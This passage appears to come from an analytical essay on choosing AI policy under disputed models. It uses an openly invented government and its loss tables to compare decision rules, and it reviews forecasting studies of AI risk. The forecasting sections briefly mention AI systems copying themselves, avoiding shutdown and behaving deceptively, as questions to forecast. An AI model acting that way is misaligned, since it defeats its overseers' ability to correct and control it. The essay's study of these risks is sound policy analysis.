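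The third reply is to treat large benefits the same way as large harms. Suppose the fast-progress model, with its tenfold harm, has a weight of 3%, and the panel and the base-rate model share the rest. Licensing ranks first, with a combined loss of 26.0 against 27.6 for evaluation capacity. Now suppose a second model is added, also at 3%, in which AI systems would soon cure major diseases and licensing would delay the cures. In this model, licensing has a loss of 400, evaluation capacity 5 and waiting 0. Licensing's combined loss rises to 37.4, and evaluation capacity ranks first at 27.4. Anyone who includes one of these models at 3% needs a reason to exclude the other.

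Symmetry doesn't solve the problem, since the two extreme models won't usually cancel out, but it stops one side from winning only because it alone imagined something enormous. The objection seems right about stakes that nobody has examined, but wrong if it means that small probabilities should never count. If a model with a weight of 3% can determine which law is chosen, its harm figures deserve at least as much scrutiny as its weight, and the analyst should publish the ranking with and without it. Some decision rules, such as those that guard against the worst case, give extreme models this influence whatever their weights.

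### Varying the value weights

So far a point of cost has counted the same as a point of harm. Let *c* be the weight on cost, with the weight on harm fixed at 1. At equal model weights, the combined losses are 20c + 5.7 for licensing, 5c + 22 for evaluation capacity and 28.3 for waiting. Licensing has the lowest loss until *c* exceeds 1.09, then evaluation capacity does, and above 1.27 waiting does. Raising the weight on cost by about 9% is therefore enough to change the choice, and few people could say whether their own weight is 1.0 or 1.1.

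Changing the value weight also moves the switching point for the fast-progress model (invented figures, with the other two models sharing the rest equally):

| Weight on cost | Licensing ranks first if the fast-progress model's weight exceeds | Option that licensing overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4% | Evaluation capacity |
| 1 | 29.4% | Evaluation capacity |
| 1.5 | 52.6% | Waiting |
| 2 | 78.9% | Waiting |

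### AI decision models that flip

Published models of decisions about AI can be just as sensitive. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models how long a society should use an AI technology that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a constant annual risk of human extinction. In the simplest model, the society should continue until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. Jones puts the current American value at about 6. With a risk of 1% a year, the ratio is 10, so the society should use the technology until people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 years of consumption.

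How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Consumption must rise 55-fold before a year of life is worth 10 if risk aversion is 1, but by only 57% if it is 2.

| Risk aversion | Years of use at 1% annual risk | Total risk of extinction | Years of use at 2% annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 0 |
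| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

Doubling the annual risk lowers the ratio to 5, which is below 6, so the society should not use the technology at all. Jones writes that his two risk figures are "completely made up" and that both fall within the range of reasonable uncertainty. A government therefore can't use the paper to decide whether to stop, but it can use the paper to see which assumptions the answer depends on.

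In a second model, the extinction risk comes all at once, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting. If AI made consumption infinite immediately, a society with risk aversion of 1 or less should accept any risk short of certain extinction, because there is no upper limit to how good life can get. This unlimited gain is the opposite of the infinite loss in the inflation study. With risk aversion of 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and the highest acceptable risk drops to 7.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, that figure rises to 30.4%, because longer lives are the same kind of benefit as the lives at risk and don't lose value as people get richer.

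In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch AI systems far more capable than humans. He considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. In his simplest case, people can expect to live another 40 years without such a system, and about 1,400 if one is launched and doesn't kill everybody. Launching at once therefore increases life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everybody is below 97%.

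*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reverses its answer twice as it adds assumptions. If the risk is 50% and safety research can't reduce it, the best choice with no discounting of the future is to launch immediately. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the best choice is never to launch. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

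The reversals follow from a short calculation. A life with annual death rate *m* and discount rate *r* is worth 1/(m + r) years. Discounting at 3% reduces 40 years to about 18 and 1,400 years to about 33, so the highest acceptable risk falls to about 44% (1 − 18/33, calculated from the unrounded values). Doubling the quality of later life raises it to about 72%, which makes a 50% risk acceptable again. Both the discount rate and the quality of later life are value judgements or close to it, so measuring the risk more precisely could not resolve this disagreement.

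### Tests that mislead

Many sensitivity tests change one number, put it back and then change the next. In the invented example, licensing stays first if the weight on cost rises to 1.05 or if the fast-progress model's weight falls to 0.31, but making both changes puts evaluation capacity first, by 26.2 to 26.4. A one-at-a-time test can also miss an option. When the panel and the base-rate model share the remainder equally, waiting does not lead on its own at any weight for the fast-progress model, although it leads on 21% of the map.

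Testing the discount rate under only one set of other assumptions can mislead, because those assumptions can reverse the direction of its effect. In the infinite-consumption case with risk aversion of 2, Jones finds that discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no effect on death rates, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves them. Bostrom likewise reports that discounting delays the best launch date when later life is no better than life now, and can bring it forward when later life is much better.

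A test can also make a ranking look more stable than it is if the range of weights leaves out the switching point. Licensing ranks first throughout if the fast-progress model's weight varies from 0.30 to 0.50, but a range of 0.20 to 0.40 is just as wide and includes the switching point. Analysts should base the range on something other than their own sense of what is reasonable, such as the weights that people chose before they saw the losses. These weights can differ widely, as they did when Epoch AI's staff weighted the same compute model.

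A test of the weights can look thorough and still leave the method of combination untouched. With the remainder shared equally, licensing overtakes evaluation capacity at very different weights (invented figures):

| Method | Weight on the fast-progress model at which licensing takes the lead |
|---|---|
| Average the losses | 29.4% |
| Average the probabilities and harms, then calculate the loss | 37.6% |
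| Pool the probabilities by the geometric mean of odds, average the harms, then calculate the loss | 48.9% |
| Weighted pairwise vote | 50% |

Averaging the losses is the only one of the four methods that favours licensing, and it does so at every weight between 0.30 and 0.36. It is still the better default for the reasons given earlier, but an analyst who uses it should show that the ranking depends on that choice. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* includes this check in its example of the dean and the students, repeating the random draws with a second method of aggregation.

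A numerical search can also miss the best option. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's work to ask how long a society should pause AI development. In August 2025 he added a note that his code had searched for the best pause only locally. The corrected version found that pausing was best in some cases the original table had missed. An analyst can guard against this by starting the search from several points, or by calculating the loss for every option on a coarse grid.

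### What to print

A published comparison should include the full loss table so readers can try their own weights. It should list any dominated options and the combined losses, since a rank alone doesn't show how close the options are. For each switching point, it should state how the other models share the remaining weight. If there are three models or families, it should also include the map, with the weight-setters' choices marked on it. It should report the rank acceptabilities for every rank, and state which weightings the analyst allowed and how the computer sampled them.

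The report should also give the switching points for the value weights, the ranking under at least one other method of combination, and the result without any model that has a low weight and very large stakes. The ranges belong in the dated document that fixes the weights, before anyone sees the losses. For the invented government, a summary could read:

Licensing ranks first at equal weights, with a combined loss of 25.7, against 27.0 for evaluation capacity and 28.3 for waiting. No option dominates another. Evaluation capacity ranks first if the fast-progress model's weight falls below 29% and the other models share the rest equally, or if cost counts 9% more than harm. Across weightings drawn uniformly from all those possible, licensing ranks first in 50% and last in 44%, but these percentages are not probabilities that licensing is the right choice. Evaluation capacity also ranks first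 after averaging the models' inputs before calculating the losses, or after taking a pairwise vote.

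## Choosing an option when the weights stay disputed

The people who set weights for the invented government could easily end up on both sides of the 29% switching point and stay there. The government would still have to choose. Some rules compare the options under each model without using agreed weights. Another approach redesigns the options until the weights matter less. (All figures for the government and its options are again invented.)

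### Rules that need no agreed weights

The most cautious rule picks the option whose highest loss under any model is smallest. The highest losses are 32 for licensing, 56 for evaluation capacity and 60 for waiting, so the government would choose licensing. Economists who measure welfare instead of loss call this rule *maximin*.

The *minimax-regret* rule works with missed opportunities instead:

regret of an option under a model = its loss − the lowest loss of any option under that model

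The rule then picks the option with the smallest maximum regret.

| | Fast-progress model | Expert panel | Base-rate model | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing now | 0 | 7 | 16 | **16** |
| Building evaluation capacity | 24 | 0 | 3 | 24 |
| Waiting | 28 | 3 | 0 | 28 |

Licensing ranks first again, but for a different reason. Its worst case now occurs under the base-rate model, where the government pays 20 to guard against an event with a 5% chance.

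A government might also decide what outcome would be good enough, then choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) call this *robust satisficing* in *What Makes A Good Decision?* If the government can bear a loss of 35, only licensing is good enough under all three models. If it can bear only 25, each option passes under two models, so the rule doesn't favor any of them. At 22, licensing passes under one model and the other two options still pass under two. Because the limit affects which option ranks first, the government should set it before anyone sees the losses.

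Parties that can't agree on a weight may still agree on a range. They can then compare each option's highest combined loss within that range. In the invented table, every option's loss rises as the fast-progress model gains weight (with the rest split equally), so the parties only need to agree on the top of the range. If the top is 50%, licensing has the lowest maximum loss, at 27.3. If it is 25%, evaluation capacity has the lowest, at 23.4, compared with 24.4 for waiting and 24.9 for licensing.

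### Extreme cases, spare options and missing models

Critics call the worst-loss rule too conservative. Suppose a moratorium costs 31 and prevents all the harm, so that its loss is 31 under every model. The rule ranks the moratorium above licensing, although its loss is only one point lower under the fast-progress model and is 7 and 10 points higher under the other two. Defenders can reply that some losses are too large to recover from, and that a country facing one should give up a lot to avoid it. That supports using the rule for irreversible harm, but gives little reason to use it for a difference between 31 and 32. The regret rule avoids this mistake, because the moratorium's maximum regret is 26.

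The regret rule has a different weakness. Adding an option that it rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose we add a subsidy for AI developers that brings benefits worth 18 and doubles the harm to 200. Its losses are 102, 22 and −8. Its maximum regret is 70, so the rule rejects it. But the subsidy is now the best option under the base-rate model, which raises licensing's maximum regret from 16 to 29. Evaluation capacity, still at 24, now ranks first.

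Supporters of the rule can say that this is right if the subsidy is a real possibility, because licensing then gives up more than anyone had noticed. The reply works only for options the government could adopt. Otherwise, someone who dislikes licensing can make the rule reject it by inventing a policy that would have great benefits if AI turned out to be harmless.

Both rules also depend on which models are on the list, as a much larger comparison from climate economics shows. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, assembled 100 climate-economy models from published components. They found the best emissions path under each model and tested each path under all 100 models. The path with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than a path that maximises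 expected welfare with equal weights on the models.

On average, emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. The largest regrets came mainly from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth. Economists still disagree about whether it does, so the decision to include those models matters a great deal.

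The change of rule may explain less of the thirty-year gap than it seems to. Rennels and colleagues also looked for the path with the smallest average regret, and it too reached zero in 2050. In a table like the invented one, the option with the smallest average regret always has the smallest average loss as well, because regret subtracts the same number from every option's loss under a given model. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the study measures regret. Part may also come from how the researchers chose the paths, since they picked the regret-based ones from the 100 candidates and optimised the equal-weights path separately.

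Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, object that these rules treat every listed model as fully possible and every other model as impossible. They propose giving each model a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1 and multiplying its regrets by that number. The degrees don't have to sum to one, so raising one doesn't require lowering the others. In the invented table, if the panel and the base-rate model each have a degree of 1, licensing has the smallest maximum regret only when the fast-progress model's degree is above two thirds. Below that, evaluation capacity usually has the smallest. This method makes the choice of which models to list less all-or-nothing, but a committee that can't agree on weights may not agree on degrees either.

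The right model may also be one that nobody has developed yet. Dominitz and Manski give an example from Cogley and Sargent's simulated central bank, which initially gives two of its three inflation models a probability of 0.01 each. Economists had not developed those two models in 1959, so a real bank could not have listed them. For such cases, Dominitz and Manski suggest setting bounds on how each option could turn out, without assigning probabilities.

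The choice then depends on the bounds. If the invented government can say only that each option's loss lies between 0 and 100, every option could have a regret of 100, so the rule doesn't separate them. If the government is sure that licensing itself adds at most 20 to the loss and never leaves more harm than the alternatives, licensing's regret can't exceed 20, while waiting's could reach 80. Licensing looks much safer, but someone who expects it to drive developers to a country with no rules would reject the bound on harm.

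### Finding where an option fails and redesigning it

All these rules choose from a fixed list. In *robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, analysts revise the list as they test it. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), illustrates the method with flood walls. Analysts test the proposed walls across many plausible futures, perhaps by regret or by the chance of flooding. From the results, they may think of a wall that nobody had considered, or find that the set of futures leaves out a difference that matters. They revise the walls and the futures and test again, until they understand the options and the trade-offs between them.

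For the invented government, an analyst could test every probability from 0 to 1 instead of only three, first assuming that evaluators keep up with AI systems and then assuming that they don't. The analyst could count an option as failing when its regret exceeds 10.

| | If evaluators keep up | If AI systems overtake them |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing fails when the probability is | below 0.125 | below 0.125 |
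| Evaluation capacity fails when it is | above 0.625 | above 0.385 |
| Waiting fails when it is | above 0.375 | above 0.375 |

Licensing fails when the danger is unlikely, and evaluation capacity fails when it is likely. If AI systems overtake the evaluators, evaluation capacity fails at an even lower probability of danger. A better option would resemble evaluation capacity when the danger is unlikely and licensing when it is likely.

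Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether there is good reason to settle for "good enough" when a government could optimise and still take robustness into account. In the invented example, the limit of 10 is arbitrary, and an option with a regret of 9 would pass as easily as one with a regret of 1. Settling for "good enough" is easier to justify when the limit represents something real, such as a fixed budget or a level of harm from which a country couldn't recover.

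### Staged rules

Suppose the government drafts a law that builds evaluation capacity now and switches to licensing when AI systems reach agreed triggers. The law leaves harm of 40 under every model, because licensing starts later than if the government required it immediately. It costs 14 under the fast-progress model, 10 under the panel and 7 under the base-rate model, because faster AI progress makes the switch earlier and more likely.

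| | Fast-progress model | Expert panel | Base-rate model | Equal weights | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rules | 38 | 18 | 9 | **21.7** | **6** |
| Licensing now | **32** | 24 | 21 | 25.7 | 16 |
| Building evaluation capacity | 56 | **17** | 8 | 27.0 | 24 |
| Waiting | 60 | 20 | **5** | 28.3 | 28 |

Staged rules don't rank first under any single model, but they have the lowest combined loss when the fast-progress model's weight is between about 5% and 60% and the other models split the rest equally. People who put that weight at 10% and people who put it at 50% can therefore support the same law. The rank acceptability of staged rules is 69%. They also remain the best option under the regret rule when the subsidy that changed its earlier result is included, with a maximum regret of 17. But licensing is still best under the worst-loss rule, with a worst loss of 32 compared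 with 38 for staged rules. Evaluation capacity still wins a pairwise vote, and it beats staged rules by one point under two of the models.

These figures assume that the triggers work. If a failed trigger is as bad as waiting, each failure under the fast-progress model raises the loss from 38 to 60. At equal weights, staged rules rank above licensing until triggers fail in about 55% of cases under that model. Under the regret rule, the threshold is about 45%.

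That margin is too small if the trigger depends on evaluators finding the danger in time. The earlier elicitation put their chance of doing so in the fast-progress world at only 30%, so the trigger would fail there in 70% of cases, and licensing at once would be better. The law needs triggers that officials can observe even when the tests lag behind, and choosing them is a separate task.

Triggers can also go off needlessly. If a false alarm under the panel or the base-rate model is as bad as licensing from the start, triggers lose their advantage over licensing when they fail in 30% of fast-model cases and go off falsely in 30% of the others. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen. A false alarm can therefore lead to a missed one later, because an embarrassed legislature may set the next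 trigger too high.

He also cites experiments with games modelled on climate negotiations. When players didn't know where a catastrophic threshold lay, or what crossing it would do, cooperation collapsed even among those who preferred to cooperate. Staged rules that several countries must adopt together could fail in the same way.

Sarma and colleagues want explicit triggers for reassessing policy, but they are wary of triggering policy responses automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. When an AI system crosses a threshold, people argue about what it means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

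The history also supports the opposite conclusion, because those milestones had no legal force and a government that did nothing broke no rule. A law could make the switch happen unless the legislature votes to stop it, which would probably reduce missed triggers but cause more false alarms. Given the invented losses, this would be worthwhile only if the rate of missed triggers fell by nearly as many percentage points as the rate of false alarms rose.

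### A pilot that ranks government capabilities

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply similar thinking to what a government should be able to do in an AI crisis. They consider four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI systems, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. For each threat, they choose three yes-or-no axes and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. The axes for loss of control are whether access to the AI system is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI systems have begun recursive self-improvement.

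A capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For each scenario, the researchers recorded whether the capability applied, whether a competent government could use it without preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They then rated its effectiveness and the damage it might do to others. They listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice.

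Several decision rules produced nearly the same order. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries led under almost all of them, whether the rule required a capability to do no harm, to have no substitute or to help in the worst scenarios. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions could do so in 4% of scenarios, and containing deployed systems could do so in 32%, more than any other capability.

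If a full study found the same, a government could start with coordination before settling how much risk to accept. But the rules that agreed all accept a capability that is only partly effective, and the one rule that disagreed requires more. Their agreement may therefore be little guide for governments that need a decisive response. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government that had only the top-ranked ones would still fail.

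Mengesha and colleagues treat the specific ranking as tentative. They assigned the ratings themselves, without an expert panel, and the scales are precise enough for ranking capabilities but too coarse for dividing a budget among them. The method also doesn't show which capabilities a particular government already has, or when to invest in the rest.

They also acknowledge that leaving out weights isn't neutral, because the mix of scenarios in the library then acts as a weighting. Half the combinations for loss of control include recursive self-improvement, regardless of how probable it is. When several scenarios fitted one combination, the researchers chose the more severe. Similarly, terrorism featured in 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios in an older American exercise, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

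### Policies for any timeline and policies for some

Sarma and colleagues divide policies by whether they depend on when transformative AI arrives. In their view, technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, trend tracking and forums for international coordination are worth having on any timeline because they build institutions and don't depend on a particular technology. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short, while waiting to see what happens to jobs before acting makes sense only if they are longer.

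This division rests on the argument that preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, developers could release dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will only have paid early for testing facilities and skilled staff that are useful anyway.

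The opposing argument is that money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones, and that badly designed rules also do damage. For example, they can obstruct open-source development and so concentrate power in a few leading laboratories.

In the invented table, both sides can be right because they describe different policies. The first argument fits building evaluation capacity, whose regret is only 3 points higher than that of waiting under the base-rate model. The second fits licensing, which has a regret of 16. The argument about lopsided losses therefore supports low-regret preparation much more clearly than it supports strict rules.

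A policy can be worthwhile on every timeline but still inadequate on one of them. Evaluation capacity has a regret of 24 under the fast-progress model, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their preparations would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. They respond by basing different policies on different kinds of evidence. Security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for workers can follow observed effects on jobs and wages, provided that the government builds the programmes in advance. This implicitly gives short timelines more weight in security policy than in employment policy, without assigning numbers.

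### Should policy use risk probabilities at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They favour resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They can point to the earlier survey in which the estimated risk of human extinction depended heavily on whether people answered in percentages or odds.

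Dropping the model weights doesn't answer this objection, because each loss in the invented table already depends on a model's probability for the event. A government that also rejected those probabilities could compare only the losses with and without the event. If the event happens, the losses are 40 for licensing, 65 for evaluation capacity (or 90 if AI systems overtake the evaluators) and 100 for waiting. If it doesn't, they are 20, 5 and 0. The maximum regrets are then 20 for licensing, at least 25 for evaluation capacity and 60 for waiting, so licensing is the best option under the regret rule.

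Discarding probabilities therefore doesn't automatically favour resilience. A resilience programme that cost 8 would beat licensing under this rule only if it left less than 52 of the 100 points of harm. The case for resilience depends on how well such programmes work, which is also uncertain, though governments can study how they coped with past epidemics and cyberattacks.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on catastrophic risk, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* for spreading probability widely across possible dates for transformative AI. His own median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years ahead. He compares a minister who adopts whichever credible timeline she likes best to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

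Ord wants governments to hedge more against transformative AI arriving early, when the world would be least prepared, but he also wants some people to keep working on slow projects. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. A government passing a single law can't divide the work as a group of people can, but staged rules give it some of the same protection.

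Other critics argue that refusing to state weights only hides them. Mogensen and Thorstad raise a version of this worry when they ask whether robust satisficing seems plausible only because people tacitly rely on probabilities. For instance, counting the futures in which an option succeeds gives every listed future the same weight.

In the invented example, an official who prefers licensing to staged rules is acting as if the fast-progress model deserved more than 60% of the weight, with the rest split equally. If she would not defend that figure, she should reconsider her preference or explain what the table leaves out.

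This is a strong objection to a single decision-maker who claims to have no view. It is weaker against a committee, whose members can support staged rules while holding quite different weights. The committee should still publish the range of weights its choice implies, so that outsiders can judge whether that range is reasonable.

### Disputes over facts and disputes over values

The same rules can cover values as well as forecasts. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) applies the regret rule to disputed climate models and disputed discount rates together, and its analysis points to a relatively low discount rate of 2% a year. The uncertainty about discount rates is both empirical and ethical, and evidence can reduce only the empirical part. Applying the regret rule across ethical views produces a compromise between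 them, and anyone can shift it by adding a more extreme view to the list.

People can also agree on an option while holding opposite views. Suppose a finance minister trusts the fast-progress model and gives cost a value weight of 0.75 and harm 0.25, while a security minister trusts the base-rate model and gives cost 0.30 and harm 0.70. The table shows their weighted losses under the original three options.

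| | Finance minister | Security minister | Forecasts and value weights averaged separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing now | 18.0 | 6.7 | **13.6** |
| Building evaluation capacity | 16.5 | 3.6 | 15.5 |
| Waiting | **15.0** | **3.5** | 15.4 |

Both ministers rank waiting first and licensing last. She expects the danger but cares mostly about cost, and he cares mostly about harm but doesn't expect any. Philippe Mongin calls agreement that rests on opposite beliefs *spurious unanimity*.

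The last column averages the two models' expected harms and, separately, the two sets of value weights. Licensing comes first, although both ministers rank it last. The average combines some of his concern about harm with some of her expectation of it, and neither minister holds that combination of views. A group that averages its beliefs and its values separately can overrule its own unanimous choice, a conflict associated with the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser.

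Averaging each minister's final losses avoids this and puts waiting first, at 9.3. But it preserves an agreement that new evidence could break. If the security minister came to accept the fast-progress model, he would want to license at once, because his loss would be 14.4 from licensing and 42 from waiting.

An analyst can find such cases by asking each person to rank the options under every model, using their own value weights. The finance minister would wait under all three models, so none of these forecasts would change her choice. It depends on her value weights, which are a matter for voters and elected officials. The security minister would license under the fast-progress model and the panel but wait under the base-rate model, so better evidence about AI progress could settle his choice.

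## Working out which disagreement to resolve first, and when to redo the ranking

Better evidence about AI progress could change the security minister's mind, but a government can't investigate everything its advisers disagree about. The *value of information* puts a figure on each dispute. It is the fall in expected loss from learning something before choosing:

value of information = lowest combined loss without the answer − average, over the possible answers, of the lowest loss with the answer

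### What an answer is worth

With equal weights and only the original three options, the invented government would license developers, at a combined loss of 25.7. (All figures for the government and its options are still invented.) Suppose it could first learn which model is right. It would license and lose 32 if the fast-progress model is right, build evaluation capacity and lose 17 if the panel is right, and wait and lose 5 if the base-rate model is right. The average loss is (32 + 17 + 5) / 3 = 18, so learning which model is right would reduce the combined loss by 7.7.

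This treats the weights as probabilities and assumes that exactly one model is right. If the equal weights are only a convention, 7.7 is a rough guide.

Suppose the government could learn only whether the fast-progress model is right. If it is, licensing still loses 32. If it isn't, the other two models remain equally likely, and the losses average 22.5 for licensing and 12.5 for both evaluation capacity and waiting. The overall average loss is (32 + 2 × 12.5) / 3 = 19, a gain of 6.7. Also learning whether the panel or the base-rate model is right would add just 1 point.

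Once staged rules are available, the government's combined loss starts at 21.7. Knowing which model is correct still lowers the loss to 18, because staged rules are never the best option when the model is known. The gain is therefore only 3.7.

| What the government learns | Gain with three options | Gain with staged rules available |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is right | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| Whether the fast-progress model is right | 6.7 | 2.7 |
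| Whether the base-rate model is right | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Whether the panel is right | 2.3 | 0.3 |

The first row is the average regret of the option the government would otherwise choose. Licensing has regrets of 0, 7 and 16, which average 7.7, and staged rules have regrets of 6, 1 and 4, which average 3.7. Settling the dispute is worth less when that option is flexible, because a flexible option already avoids the worst mistakes.

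### Dropping disputes that can't change the choice

The analyst can list the disagreements and try the plausible answers to each in the loss table. If every answer leads to the same choice, resolving that disagreement won't change the decision. For instance, at equal weights licensing beats the other two original options whenever the panel's probability is above 0.10, so settling whether it should be 0.15 or 0.30 wouldn't change the choice among those three.

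The estimate of the harm that evaluation capacity leaves in the fast-progress world deserves more attention. If it fell from 85 to below 78, evaluation capacity would rank above licensing. With staged rules available, the estimate would have to fall below 58 for evaluation capacity to rank first. A trial that timed evaluators on a new AI system might provide some evidence within months.

This check needs the combined losses because the dispute over the growth rate can change which option ranks first overall, even though licensing ranks first within the fast-progress model whether the probability is 0.40 or 0.80. At 0.40, licensing's lead within that model is so much smaller that evaluation capacity has the lower combined loss, 21.3 against 24.3. If the two probabilities are equally likely, learning which is right reduces the expected combined loss by 1.5. If staged rules are also an option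 and their cost stays the same, they rank first at both probabilities, so the dispute doesn't affect the choice.

### Setting the gain against the delay

An answer is useful only if it arrives while the option is still open, and the event could happen during the wait. Suppose the government does nothing for a year and then learns which model is right. Suppose also that the chance of the event is the same every year, and that each year of an option costs a fifth of its five-year total.

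Under the fast-progress model, there is a 17% chance that the event happens in the unprotected year. Licensing after that year would cost 16 and the expected harm would be 0.167 × 100 + 0.433 × 20, so the total loss would be 41.4 instead of 32. The loss under the panel rises from 17 to 17.7, and the base-rate loss stays at 5. The average loss is 21.4. Waiting a year for a certain answer therefore beats licensing now by 4.3 points, but beats adopting staged rules now by only 0.3.

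Real evidence is less certain. Suppose an indicator has an 80% chance of appearing during the year if the fast-progress model is right, and a 20% chance if either of the others is. With the original three options, waiting to see whether it appears gives an expected loss of 24.3, slightly lower than licensing at once. If staged rules are available throughout, waiting gives 24.0, while adopting them now gives 21.7. The government does better to adopt staged rules now and watch for the indicator.

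### Eight weeks of argument

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute looked for near-term observations that would settle one of the widest disagreements about AI. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants were 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts referred by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community.

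The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of these questions would be resolved by 2030. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

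The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these shifts had little to do with the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI systems had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying themselves autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or about 5%. Otherwise the two sides mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies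 and AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of capability hardly mattered to either side.

Much of the disagreement lay beyond 2030. Both groups saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the median date by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

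Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

Resolving a disagreement between forecasts may not matter for every decision. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

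The institute judges a question by how far the answer would move a belief, not by how much it would improve a decision. In its example, a concerned participant who starts at 25% thinks there is a one-in-five chance of an answer that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. Any other answer would raise it to 29.7%. A sceptic who starts at 1% would move to either 3.37% or 0.41%.

If these were probabilities of the invented government's event, and evaluation capacity left harm of 60, an answer that lowered the concerned participant's estimate to 6.2% would make her switch from evaluation capacity to waiting. Switching would save 8.7 − 6.2 = 2.5 points. The chance of that answer is one in five, so the question is worth 0.5 points to her. The sceptic would wait whatever the answer, so the question is worth nothing to him, even though his estimate might more than triple.

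### Questions designed to change minds

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find better questions. A conditional tree starts from the probability of a final outcome, here human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and branches on earlier events that would raise or lower it. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, turned their suggestions into 75 questions, and asked sceptical superforecasters and concerned experts to rate a selection. Each question's score is the share of a person's uncertainty about the final outcome that the answer would remove on average.

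| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: score | Experts: chance | Experts: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16% | 3.55% | 37% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 33% | 1.68% | 17% | 0.64% |
| An expert panel judges extinction-level pathogens possible and soon feasible at low cost | 39% | 1.37% | 25% | 0.18% |
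| After a costly incident, developers or experts conclude that a leading laboratory's AI system behaved deceptively | 32% | 0.98% | 66% | 0.85% |
| AI systems autonomously buy over $1 million of goods or services a year | 35% | 0.02% | 54% | 0.98% |

Among the superforecasters, the 2030 questions from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as popular questions from forecasting websites. The order within the table is much less reliable. Only seven or eight superforecasters and four or five experts rated each question, and none of the differences between questions was statistically significant. One superforecaster produced most of the top score. This forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so cases where it happens made up half of the forecaster's total risk estimate. The question about autonomous purchases,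 which the researchers had picked at random from the low-ranked questions, came second among the experts.

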